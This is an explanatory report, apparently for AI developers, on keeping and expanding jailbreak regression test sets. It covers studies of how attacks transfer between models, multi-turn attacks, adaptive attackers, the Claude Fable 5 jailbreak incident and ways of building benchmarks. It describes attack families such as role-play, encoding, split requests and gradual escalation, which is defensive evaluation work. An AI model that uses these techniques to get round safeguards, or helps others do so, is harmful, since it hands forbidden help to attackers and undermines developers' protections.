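The researchers then gave each of the 75 models the same post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice per model, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

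Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the share of coherent responses that weren't refusals. They correlated these rates between every pair of models and corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation | If a prompt works on one model at least 9 times in 10, how often it does so on the other | How often a template's lead of 10 to 20 points reverses |
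|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the change comes from the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. This order held for all 25 mixtures. The drop between pretraining runs also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, with different safety data, and in 1,200 responses that two of the researchers labeled by hand. Repeating a pretraining run from its own seed didn't reproduce its weak points either. Models from the repeated runs had an average correlation of only 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in GPU calculations can change the course of training.

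A model's weak points are distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run it came from. Comparing which prompts worked was enough to match one model from each of the 75 runs to its sibling from the same run every time. Using only 50 randomly chosen prompts gave the correct match 98% of the time.

Part of the prompt set combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. Those percentages may exaggerate how much the attacks' strength changes, because each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts and a small shift can change which of several similarly strong templates comes first. But even when one template led another by more than 20 points, the order reversed in 8.9% of pairs from different runs, compared with 0.05% of pairs from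 the same run.

The developer therefore needs to know whether Model B comes from the same pretraining run as Model A. If only the post-training has changed, prompts collected on Model A should still cover most of Model B's weak points. If Model B comes from a new pretraining run, the old prompts can make it look safer than it is.

In the study, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a second model from another training run on the same data. Both models had received the same safety training, so the drop did not show that the second was safer. Similarly, if Model A fails on 40% of the prompts that work best against it, Model B could fail on about 37% of them without being any safer.

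A 7% relative drop is modest, so an old corpus can still measure much of a new model's vulnerability. Keeping only the few templates that worked best on Model A to save money is riskier, because the strongest attacks on Model B may not be among them.

OpenAI's newer tests could have a similar bias. According to *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A later model that fails on different cases will tend to score better on such a set, even if it is equally unsafe overall. If OpenAI used GPT-4o to help choose those cases, the bias would favor gpt-5-main, which makes its two significant losses to GPT-4o more notable.

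The study has limits. Its largest models have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use, and all of them come from one family. The researchers chose that size because they needed several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and larger runs cost much more. They also measured how often the models didn't refuse, which doesn't always mean the models gave harmful help. Their judge missed so many refusals that an audit by the researchers lowered the estimated average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Leading models fail far less often, and nobody has shown whether their weak points shift more or less between runs.

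To check for this bias, the developer should record which model each prompt was meant for and report results separately for each group. If Model B improves only on prompts that testers found by attacking Model A, the improvement probably comes from how the testers chose the prompts. The corpus should therefore include prompts that testers wrote without trying them on any model. Scale's red-teamers wrote 91.5% of their prompts without targeting a particular model.

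The developer should also rerun Model A on its own saved prompts before using them as a baseline, because some will have worked only by luck. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing each model's worst prompts from half of its responses and measuring the failure rate on the other half.

### Attackers left behind

Attackers can improve while a fixed prompt set stays the same. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how an attack's success depends on the capabilities of the attacker and the target. They removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models and used these models as attackers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using four published methods that imitate human red-teamers. An attack had up to 25 tries at each request and counted as successful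 if any try worked.

The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell especially quickly once a target scored higher than the strongest attacker. For each target, attack success follows an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two models' scores changes. Attacks usually work when the attacker scores well above the target and rarely work when it scores well below.

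This suggests that an old corpus can understate the current risk in two ways. Suppose a language model from 2024 wrote the developer's prompts. Each new release is more capable than the last, so its lead over the 2024 model grows and it fails on fewer of the stored prompts. Meanwhile, real attackers can use newer models, which tend to write better attacks. The failure rate on the corpus could fall every year even if a current attacker succeeded as often as before.

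Panfilov and colleagues didn't test stored prompts, so applying their result to a corpus of them is an inference. Their attackers revised their prompts after reading the target's replies, while stored prompts stay fixed. Stored prompts probably age faster as a result, but the study didn't measure this.

Robustness depends on more than capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, and the researchers had to exclude them when fitting the overall trend for targets. The researchers suggest that heavy safety training can keep a model resistant to stronger attackers for longer.

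They also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. This prediction is much less certain than the measured trends because it is an extrapolation that uses a single MMLU-Pro score to represent a human attacker's ability. If it is right, prompts that people wrote years ago will lose their value in the same way.

To check for this problem, the developer can give an old attacker model and a current one the same 40 harmful requests and the same number of tries against Model B. If the current attacker succeeds much more often, the stored prompts probably understate the risk.

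Success rates for the corpus and the current attacker are comparable only if both are measured over the same number of tries. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 25 tries would succeed at least once 22% of the time. A developer that compared this 22% with the corpus's single-try rate of 1% would wrongly conclude that the current attacker was far stronger.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's estimates of attackers' costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. These estimates also become outdated, but repeating the search with newer tools can update them.

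### Why an aged corpus is still worth running

An old prompt set can still show whether known failures have returned. A later round of training may weaken a refusal that an earlier round taught, and a newly pretrained model has to learn every refusal again. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the model has trained on the prompts, because the developer wants to know whether that training still works.

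A saturated corpus is also good at detecting large changes. If a model has passed the same 400 prompts in many runs, twenty new failures would leave little doubt that its behavior had changed. Anthropic keeps running its saturated tests for this reason. Early in Claude Opus 4.6's training, those tests showed that the model was refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it in later training.

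Keeping the old prompts takes little work because the developer already has them, along with a judge and a history of results. Old attacks also remain available online, so a new model vulnerable to them would be easy to abuse.

The developer should keep running the old corpus on every version but report the result as resistance to known attacks. The corpus can support the claim that no known jailbreak has returned, provided the run was valid and the prompts still cover the failures the developer has fixed. To claim that the model has become more robust, the developer needs results from prompts that can still make it fail.

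## When to expand the corpus

Developers expand a corpus either to measure the failure rate more precisely, by adding more prompts of the kinds it already contains, or to cover attacks or uses it leaves out, by adding new kinds. Neither approach can replace the other, so the developer should work out which problem it has before writing new prompts.

### More of the same kind or a new kind

Suppose the developer doubles its corpus by writing 40 more harmful requests and putting them into the same 10 templates. If the 800 prompts were independent, doubling the corpus would lower the upper bound that a clean run puts on the failure rate from 0.75% to 0.37%. But at a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the original 400 prompts count as about 82 independent ones, and the 800 count as only about 90. Adding more requests can't raise that count above 100, because the corpus still has only 10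 templates. Writing 10 new templates for the original 40 requests would also produce 800 prompts, but they would count as about 163 independent ones.

Measuring more precisely doesn't help with attacks that the corpus lacks. If all 20 templates are single messages in English, running them more times won't help the developer learn how the model handles long conversations or other languages.

A few prompts of a new kind don't measure the failure rate precisely. If the developer adds 10 prompts from a new attack family and Model B refuses them all, its failure rate on that family could still be as high as 26%. The developer would need 59 prompts with no failures to bring that upper bound below 5%.

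Collecting more data of the same kind is the right choice when the corpus covers the risk but the result is unclear. When the developer compared Models A and B, the increase in the failure rate could have been anywhere from about zero to 2.3 percentage points, and the margin was 0.5 points. More responses might settle that comparison, but new attack families wouldn't.

A reported jailbreak can call for more testing within a prompt family the corpus already covers, or for a new family. Suppose a user gets forbidden help from Model B with a role-play prompt, although Model B passed all 40 role-play prompts in the corpus. If its true failure rate on role-play is 2%, trying each of the 40 prompts once would miss the weakness 45% of the time, so the developer needs more tries or more prompts in that family. If nothing in the corpus resembles the reported attack, the developer needs to add prompts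 that do, because extra tries on the existing ones would not have found it.

### Events that call for new kinds of prompts

The clearest reason to add a new kind of prompt is a new attack family. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes two families that Anthropic found could defeat an earlier version of its classifiers, the filters that screen requests and responses. One breaks up a harmful request and spreads the pieces through harmless text. The other makes the response impossible to interpret without the request. Anthropic replaced its separate request and response filters with one that reads the whole exchange, which roughly halved the rate at which testing found high-risk vulnerabilities.

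A developer that adds attacks of the second type also has to check its judge. A judge that reads only the response may label a disguised answer harmless, and the new prompts would then add false passes to the results.

The corpus needs new prompts before support for a new language, tool or type of input launches. When Ford and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, they found that attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 with text prompts but more often with prompts that included images. A text-only corpus would have shown only the improvement. Tools also change what counts as a failure, because a model that can run code can carry out a harmful request without describing it. The judge therefore needs a record of the model's actions as well as its final message.

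New capabilities can make old requests dangerous. A request to find an obscure software flaw is harmless until the model is capable enough to find it. Anthropic designed the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing many simpler searches. That boundary moves as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

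Policies also change. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and may move some between categories. It aims to block high-risk dual-use requests, such as those for penetration testing, which security professionals do legitimately, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. If it later allows these requests from verified professionals, a response that counts as a failure today would be correct for them.

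After a policy change, the developer should first have the judge relabel the stored responses under the new rules, since that requires no new runs. The developer can then write prompts for requests that became relevant only under the new rules.

### What single messages miss: Cisco's study of 15 models

A May 2026 study by Conley and Chang, of Cisco's AI security team, suggests how much a corpus of single messages, like the developer's, can miss. They gave each of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI the same 2,006 single-message prompts. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the models, in which the attacker could change its approach after each reply. Its strategies included adopting a persona, rephrasing a refused request, splitting it into parts and escalating gradually.

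The next table shows attack success rates for nine of the models. The single-turn rates for Nova Lite and Nova Micro are calculated from their multi-turn rates and the differences Cisco reports.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
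| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost the same single-turn rate, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest, 80 points higher. The margin of error on each single-turn rate was about 2 points. Cisco could have cut it to 0.2 points by testing a hundred times as many single messages, but the two models would still have looked almost equally safe.

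The size of each model's change is harder to interpret because the two sets contain different material, and the single-turn rate counts prompts while the multi-turn rate counts attacks that can take several messages, which gives the attacker more chances. But the rates for all three Nova models fell, which is good evidence that the two tests measure different weaknesses. If the multi-turn attacks were simply harder to resist, every model's rate should have risen.

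Cisco doesn't establish why the Nova models did better in conversations. They may have failed to follow some of the longer attacks, as Huang and colleagues found with small models, or the multi-turn set may have included fewer of the requests they handle badly.

Turning reasoning on lowered Grok's single-turn rate by about 10 points and its multi-turn rate by about 45. A developer who tested only single messages would have noticed that the setting mattered but greatly underestimated its effect in conversations.

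Cisco recommends that developers report results for each attack strategy and review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet that condition. The rule would miss Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold but by only 9 points, so a developer with a very safe model should also look at the ratio between the two rates.

Cisco also suggests holding a release if the failure rate on any of the three most successful attack procedures, or the three worst kinds of content, rises by more than 3 points. It chose that threshold because the largest margin of error for any model's full single-turn set was 2.11 points. A single procedure covers only some of those prompts, so its margin is wider. With 100 prompts and a failure rate of 37.5%, the margin would be about 9.5 points, so chance could easily produce a 3-point rise.

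Cisco sells security products, and in its summary of the study it argues for protections outside the model and mentions its product Cisco AI Defense. Conley and Chang used existing success labels without rechecking them and tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. The prompt sets include attacks that Cisco selected because they often work. These technical limits make the exact rates doubtful estimates of everyday risk, but they don't easily explain why the models' ranking changed so much.

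### Testing whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), which draws on the company's own experience, also recommends longer tests. According to Business Standard, one example involves a user who presents a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people. Testing each question separately would miss that intention.

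A developer could store the user's side of such a conversation and replay it to each new model. This is cheap and repeatable, but a message written to answer Model A's refusal may make no sense if Model B asked a question instead. According to Business Standard, Anthropic uses a second AI model to play the user and respond to the tested model. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

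Under that scoring rule, longer conversations are more likely to fail. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing on each reply, it will fail about 10% of five-reply conversations and 18% of ten-reply ones. The developer therefore has to keep the maximum length the same for both models. It also has to record the simulated user's version and instructions, since a more persuasive simulated user would raise the failure rate even if the tested model stayed the same. Conversations will still differ between runs, so the developer has to test each model several times.

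Tests with tools add the risk that the model will affect systems outside the test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection. A developer that expands its corpus to cover tools should set up a closed environment first.

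### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to an Anthropic model over a jailbreak that pre-release testing had not prevented. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Fable 5's classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

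Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government bodies, private organizations and the company's own teams had already spent thousands of hours red-teaming those safeguards and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that over 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty had also produced none. But according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the UK's AI institute had made early progress toward one.

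Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and given access to routine defensive work.

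US officials took the matter much more seriously. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that Amazon told senior officials its researchers had obtained information related to cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. It also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never raised it in their conversations.

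Anthropic's evidence is specific, and other researchers could check it if they had the prompts, while the government's case has reached the public mostly through unnamed sources. But Anthropic had a strong interest in concluding that the jailbreak was minor. Its comparison with weaker models covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and doesn't show what an attacker could have achieved by developing the technique further.

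The two sides also appear to have judged different things. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, however easily it works. An official could accept that rating and still worry that someone had bypassed a safeguard within days of launch. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* notes that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use.

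A confirmed jailbreak belongs in the corpus whether the harm is mild or severe, so a developer doesn't have to settle a dispute about severity before adding it. The severity should determine how quickly the developer responds and whether to block a release if the jailbreak works again even once.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Access returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. When the classifier misses the technique, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

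A regression test for this jailbreak would check whether the fix still works in later versions. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of attempts get through, the developer would need 299 independent attempts, all of them blocked. The developer should run them on the complete system, because the fix is a separate classifier.

The test also has to record which model answered. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If Opus 4.8 answers, a judge that sees only the final text might record a failure even though the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. For each attempt, the developer should store both whether the classifier blocked the request and whether the user received forbidden help.

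Harmless coding requests belong in the same test, because a classifier that blocked all programming would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more of these requests during routine coding and debugging, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

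Even a perfect score would show resistance only to this technique and the variants in the test. Amazon found a bypass after thousands of hours of red-teaming, and a test built from that bypass can't measure how many others remain.

### Estimating how many attacks remain unseen

Statisticians have a method for a related problem. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing, so it has the name Good–Turing. It uses the attack types that appeared only once in a red-team exercise to estimate the chance that the next successful jailbreak will be of a new type:

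P(new type) ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of successful jailbreaks and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

Suppose testers find 60 successful jailbreaks against Model B and sort them into 14 types:

| Attack types | Jailbreaks of each type | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 18 | 18 |
| Encoding | 12 | 12 |
| Translation | 8 | 8 |
| Fiction | 6 | 6 |
| Two other types | 3 | 6 |
| Two other types | 2 | 4 |
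| Six other types | 1 | 6 |

Six of the 60 jailbreaks are the only example of their type, so the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new type is 6/60, or 10%. The reasoning is that if one jailbreak were removed from the set at random, there would be a 6 in 60 chance that its type didn't appear among the other 59, and it would look new to someone who had seen only those.

The estimate is rough because it is based on so few jailbreaks. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from about zero to 20%. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the next ten successful jailbreaks would be of a new type, so the developer should probably extend the exercise.

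The same counts can help the developer decide what to add. A corpus with only role-play, encoding, translation and fiction covers the types behind 44 of the 60 jailbreaks, or 73%. Adding the four types that appeared two or three times would raise that to 90%. The estimated chance of an unseen type would stay at 10%, because it depends only on what the testers found.

The estimate depends on how the testers define a type. If they put the six rare attacks into one group called "other", no type appears only once and the estimate falls to zero. Repeated submissions also distort the estimate. If one tester sends 60 more rewordings of a successful role-play prompt, the total rises to 120 jailbreaks and the estimate falls to 5%, though nobody has learned anything about other attacks. The testers should agree on the types in advance and count close copies by the same person only once.

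Good–Turing's main assumption is that the next jailbreak comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, which is false when attackers adapt. Someone who finds that Model B now refuses role-play will try something else. If the developer completely fixed all 14 types, the chance that the next successful jailbreak is a new type would be 100%, not the estimated 10%. Good–Turing can help a developer decide whether to continue an exercise with the same testers and the same model, but it can't estimate the risk after the developer has fixed the jailbreaks they found.

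### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers shouldn't use fixed prompt sets to measure robustness at all. They tuned their attacks to each of 12 recent defenses, using methods including automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defense needs testing against attackers who know how it works and try hard to break it.

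Later work supports part of this argument. In Cisco's study, even the Claude models failed on 11% to 16% of multi-turn attacks, compared with only 2% to 4% of single messages. Cisco also cites a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues that found a strong positive correlation between models' general capabilities and their scores on fixed adversarial tests, and a much weaker one for adaptive tests. A better score on a fixed set could therefore partly reflect a more capable model.

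Amy Chang, one of the study's two researchers, went further, telling Help Net Security in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use." That seems too strong given her own data. Single messages succeeded against Nova Lite more than twice as often as multi-turn attacks did, so an attacker would have good reason to use single messages.

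Adaptive tests are much harder to repeat, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with their automated attack. Human testers also learn, so if the same team attacks Model A in March and Model B in September, Model B may do worse only because the team has improved. Adaptive tests also cost more.

The developer can reduce these problems by storing an automated attacker as carefully as it stores prompts. It keeps the attacking model, its instructions and the number of tries the same, and runs the attacker several times against both Model A and Model B. This makes the comparison fair, but a stored attacker becomes outdated just as stored prompts do, so the developer should also run a current attacker on both models.

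Nasr and colleagues are right that a low failure rate on a fixed corpus shouldn't be the main evidence for a claim of robustness. But to tell whether a recent change weakened the model, a developer needs a test it can repeat exactly. It should run the fixed corpus after every change and use adaptive attacks before major releases or when the safeguards change.

If the adaptive attacks succeed much more often than the stored prompts, the developer should first check that both tests define failure the same way and allow a comparable number of tries. If the difference remains, the corpus has a gap in coverage, and the successful attacks will show which kinds of prompts or conversations are missing.

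### Choosing a response

Some warning signs call for a repair instead of more prompts, and the most important is a faulty judge. Business Standard reports Anthropic's concern that an AI judge can pass a harmful answer just because the model attached a warning to it. If the developer responded by writing 1,000 new prompts, the judge would make the same mistake on those.

The table applies to signals that the developer has already confirmed. Confirming a jailbreak report, for instance, requires reproducing the jailbreak and having a person judge that the response gave forbidden help.

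| Signal | Response | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for the increase in failures includes the release margin | Collect more responses to prompts of the same kind | Before the release decision |
| A jailbreak works and the corpus has nothing like it | Fix the weakness, then add the jailbreak, variants and harmless counterparts | At once for severe harm, otherwise before the next release |
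| A jailbreak works and the corpus already covers its family | Fix the weakness, then add prompts and tries within that family | At once for severe harm, otherwise before the next release |
| Researchers describe a new attack family | Try a sample on the current release, then add the family and check the judge on it | Within days if the sample works, otherwise at the next planned update |
| The product gains a language, tool or input type | Add prompts that use it | Before launch |
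| The model becomes able to answer requests that were too hard for earlier versions | Add those requests if the answers could cause harm | Before launch |
| The safety policy changes | Relabel stored responses, then add prompts for newly forbidden or allowed requests | Before the new policy takes effect |
| Adaptive attacks succeed far more often than stored prompts | Add the missing attack types or conversations | Before the next major release, or at once for severe harm |
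| Many attack types appear only once in a red-team exercise | Extend the exercise before choosing what to add | Before the testers leave |
| Nearly every recent release passes every prompt | Keep the old prompts and add harder ones | At the next planned update |
| The judge mislabels responses | Do not expand; repair the judge and relabel stored responses | Before anyone uses the results |
| The positive control produces no failures, or many responses are invalid | Do not expand; repair the test and rerun it | Before anyone uses the results |
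| Failures rise although the developer changed nothing | Do not expand; check the settings, filters and judge, and whether the provider changed the model | At once |

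## Selecting and admitting new prompts

A developer expanding its corpus has to find candidate prompts and choose among them, and that choice can bias every later comparison. If the developer keeps only the prompts that jailbroke its current model, the next model will look safer than it is.

### Where candidates come from

A prompt from a confirmed incident is a strong candidate because someone has already used it to get forbidden help. But the developer hears only about failures that someone noticed and reported, and an attacker who finds a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

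Human red-teamers can find jailbreaks before attackers do. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes manual red-teaming as highly effective but slow, hard to scale and poor at covering rare exploits.

User conversations contain tricks that no professional has thought of, in the words that people use. WildTeaming, a 2024 project, used software to collect jailbreak strategies that people had devised, then applied them to plain harmful requests to make new prompts. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues found that these prompts succeeded 63.2% of the time on average across ten models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench. Conversations can't reveal attacks on features that haven't launched, and software that searches them for jailbreaks will miss the ones it doesn't recognize. The developer also needs permission to use the conversations and has to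 remove personal details.

Automated generation can easily produce thousands of candidate prompts, but many repeat the same few themes or are unlike anything a user would write.

New laws and policies can identify harms that nobody has tried yet. Because they describe harms rather than techniques, the developer can use them to write new requests but not new attack templates.

### Jailbreak Distillation: selecting with development models

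Jailbreak Distillation turns existing attacks into a fixed prompt set. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and four small open-weight "development models". They ran published attacks against these models to create candidate prompts and counted how many of the models each candidate broke. They selected 500 prompts and tested them on models that they hadn't used to build the set.

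The prompts that broke the most development models had an average attack success rate of 81.8% on the other models, compared with 53.1% for prompts drawn at random from the pool. But a regression test also needs prompts that distinguish between models. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 39 had 95% intervals that didn't overlap when tested with the random prompts, but only 32 did with the most successful prompts, because a prompt that breaks nearly every model can't distinguish between them.

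A third rule chose the most successful prompts for each request in turn. It separated 38 pairs with a success rate of 73.3% and covered all 200 requests, whereas keeping the most successful prompts overall covered only 77.5% of them. That makes it the best of the three for a regression test.

The set is also easy to renew. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it without any of the original prompts, only 4 of 45 pairs of models changed order in the ranking. However, they worked only in English and didn't measure over-refusal. Most of the models they tested failed on most of the prompts, so the results may not apply to a model that fails on 1% of them.

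### AIR-BENCH Live: finding new harms in regulation

Jailbreak Distillation can't add a harm that is missing from its starting requests. Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, describes a pipeline that looks for new harms in regulation:

1. Software searches 16 government and policy sources for clauses that name a harm a test could check. A person reviews them.
2. A language model compares each clause with the benchmark's existing risk categories and either matches it to one or proposes a new category. A person reviews the result.
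3. The language model writes eight prompts for each category, imitating the style of randomly chosen personas. A larger model criticizes the prompts, the smaller one revises them, and five go forward.
4. The software makes a second version of each prompt that appeals to authority, then translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

In the reported run, the benchmark grew from 314 categories to 335. The 21 new categories came from 31 clauses across seven jurisdictions and include stealing model weights and using synthetic media to manipulate elections. The pipeline also rewrote the old prompts. On a scale where 1 means refusal and 0 means full compliance, 14 models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new English prompts than on the 2024 version.

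GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore don't measure how the models themselves would have answered. The study didn't test whether the filters also block harmless requests.

The same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the prompts and judged the responses, and the pipeline uses only one attack technique. It also draws only on government policies, so a new category may cover something that a particular developer allows. Many models scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries, perhaps partly because their developers consider such advice acceptable.

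### Jailbreak-Zero: coverage, diversity and plausibility

Hu and colleagues also start from policies. They give an attacking model one of 14 safety policies and ask for thousands of prompts that would make a target model violate that policy, without suggesting any jailbreak strategies. The target model answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as successful only if a judge finds all five answers unsafe.

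They measure the results in three ways. Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. Plausibility, which they call fidelity, is how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages, as scored by a small language model. The table gives the results against Llama 3.1 8B.

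| Method | Policies covered, out of 14 | Topics per policy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Ask for topics that differ from earlier successes | 8 | 225 | 0.474 |
| Steer the wording toward real users' messages | 8 | 176 | 0.498 |
| Train the attacking model on its successes | 13 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Train it on varied successes and plausible wording | 12 | 321 | 0.506 |

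Without training, improving diversity or plausibility reduced coverage somewhat. Training the attacking model only on its successes greatly improved coverage but made the prompts less varied and less plausible. The combined training did better than the unadjusted method on all three measures, though it covered one fewer policy than training for success alone. Coverage and diversity matter most to a developer looking for unknown weaknesses, while one estimating how often ordinary users will see failures needs plausible prompts.

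The researchers chose their thresholds by hand and didn't test the leading reasoning models. Their five-out-of-five rule is also too strict for a regression corpus. A prompt that works half the time has only a 3% chance of passing, yet borderline prompts are the most useful for detecting changes between versions.

### From 300 candidates to 100 prompts

Suppose the developer collects 300 candidate prompts before testing Model C, the successor to Model B. Of these, 180 came with a report that they had worked on Model B. Testers wrote the other 120 without trying them on any model.

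| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove near-duplicates | 80 | 220 |
| Confirm that the request breaks the policy | 25 | 195 |
| Reproduce reported failures | 30 | 165 |
| Check the judge on the new kinds of response | 15 | 150 |
| Write harmless counterparts | 10 | 140 |
| Balance the attack families | 40 | 100 |

Hu and colleagues find near-duplicates by listing the pairs of neighboring tokens in each prompt. They treat two prompts as duplicates if the pairs they share make up at least a third of all the pairs that appear in either prompt. The developer should compare requests and templates separately, as when searching training data. Someone then has to group the remaining prompts by meaning to catch paraphrases. The developer keeps one prompt from each group at random, since keeping the most successful one would bias the corpus.

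Next, a person checks each request against the current policy. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that some harmful requests from the public set JailbreakBench succeed without any attack, even on newer models, possibly because updated policies no longer forbid them. If the developer admitted a request that the policy allows, the test would record a failure whenever the model answered it as intended.

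Of the remaining 195 candidates, 120 have a reported failure. The developer sends each of those to Model B another 20 times, and 30 never produce a failure. The reports may still be right, because no failures in 20 tries is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the developer sets those 30 aside for more testing. The other 75 candidates skip this step because nobody has claimed that they work.

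The judge needs checking because new attacks can produce unfamiliar kinds of response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) had to leave one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

Compared with human labels, the v1.0 judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its false-positive rate must have been lower across the whole benchmark, because it flagged only 18.65% of all responses under attack. Its error rate must therefore vary considerably with the kind of response, so accuracy on familiar responses doesn't show that a judge will be accurate on new ones.

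False alarms are especially harmful at this stage because one may be the developer's only reason for admitting a prompt. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that widely used judging methods based on GPT-4 overestimated attack success by an average of 27%. The developer has people label responses from Model B and the positive control. The labelers find that the judge can't reliably classify the responses to 15 candidate prompts, so the developer sets those prompts aside until it has repaired the judge.

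The developer then pairs each remaining candidate with a harmless counterpart. *TERM* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, uses two existing sets of harmless prompts that can look unsafe: XSTest, with 250 prompts, and OKTest, with 300. Neither set matches the candidates' topics and templates, so the developer writes its own counterparts, as it did for the original corpus. Writing them can also expose ambiguous requests. The reviewers can't agree on what would make ten of the candidates harmless, so the developer drops those ten.

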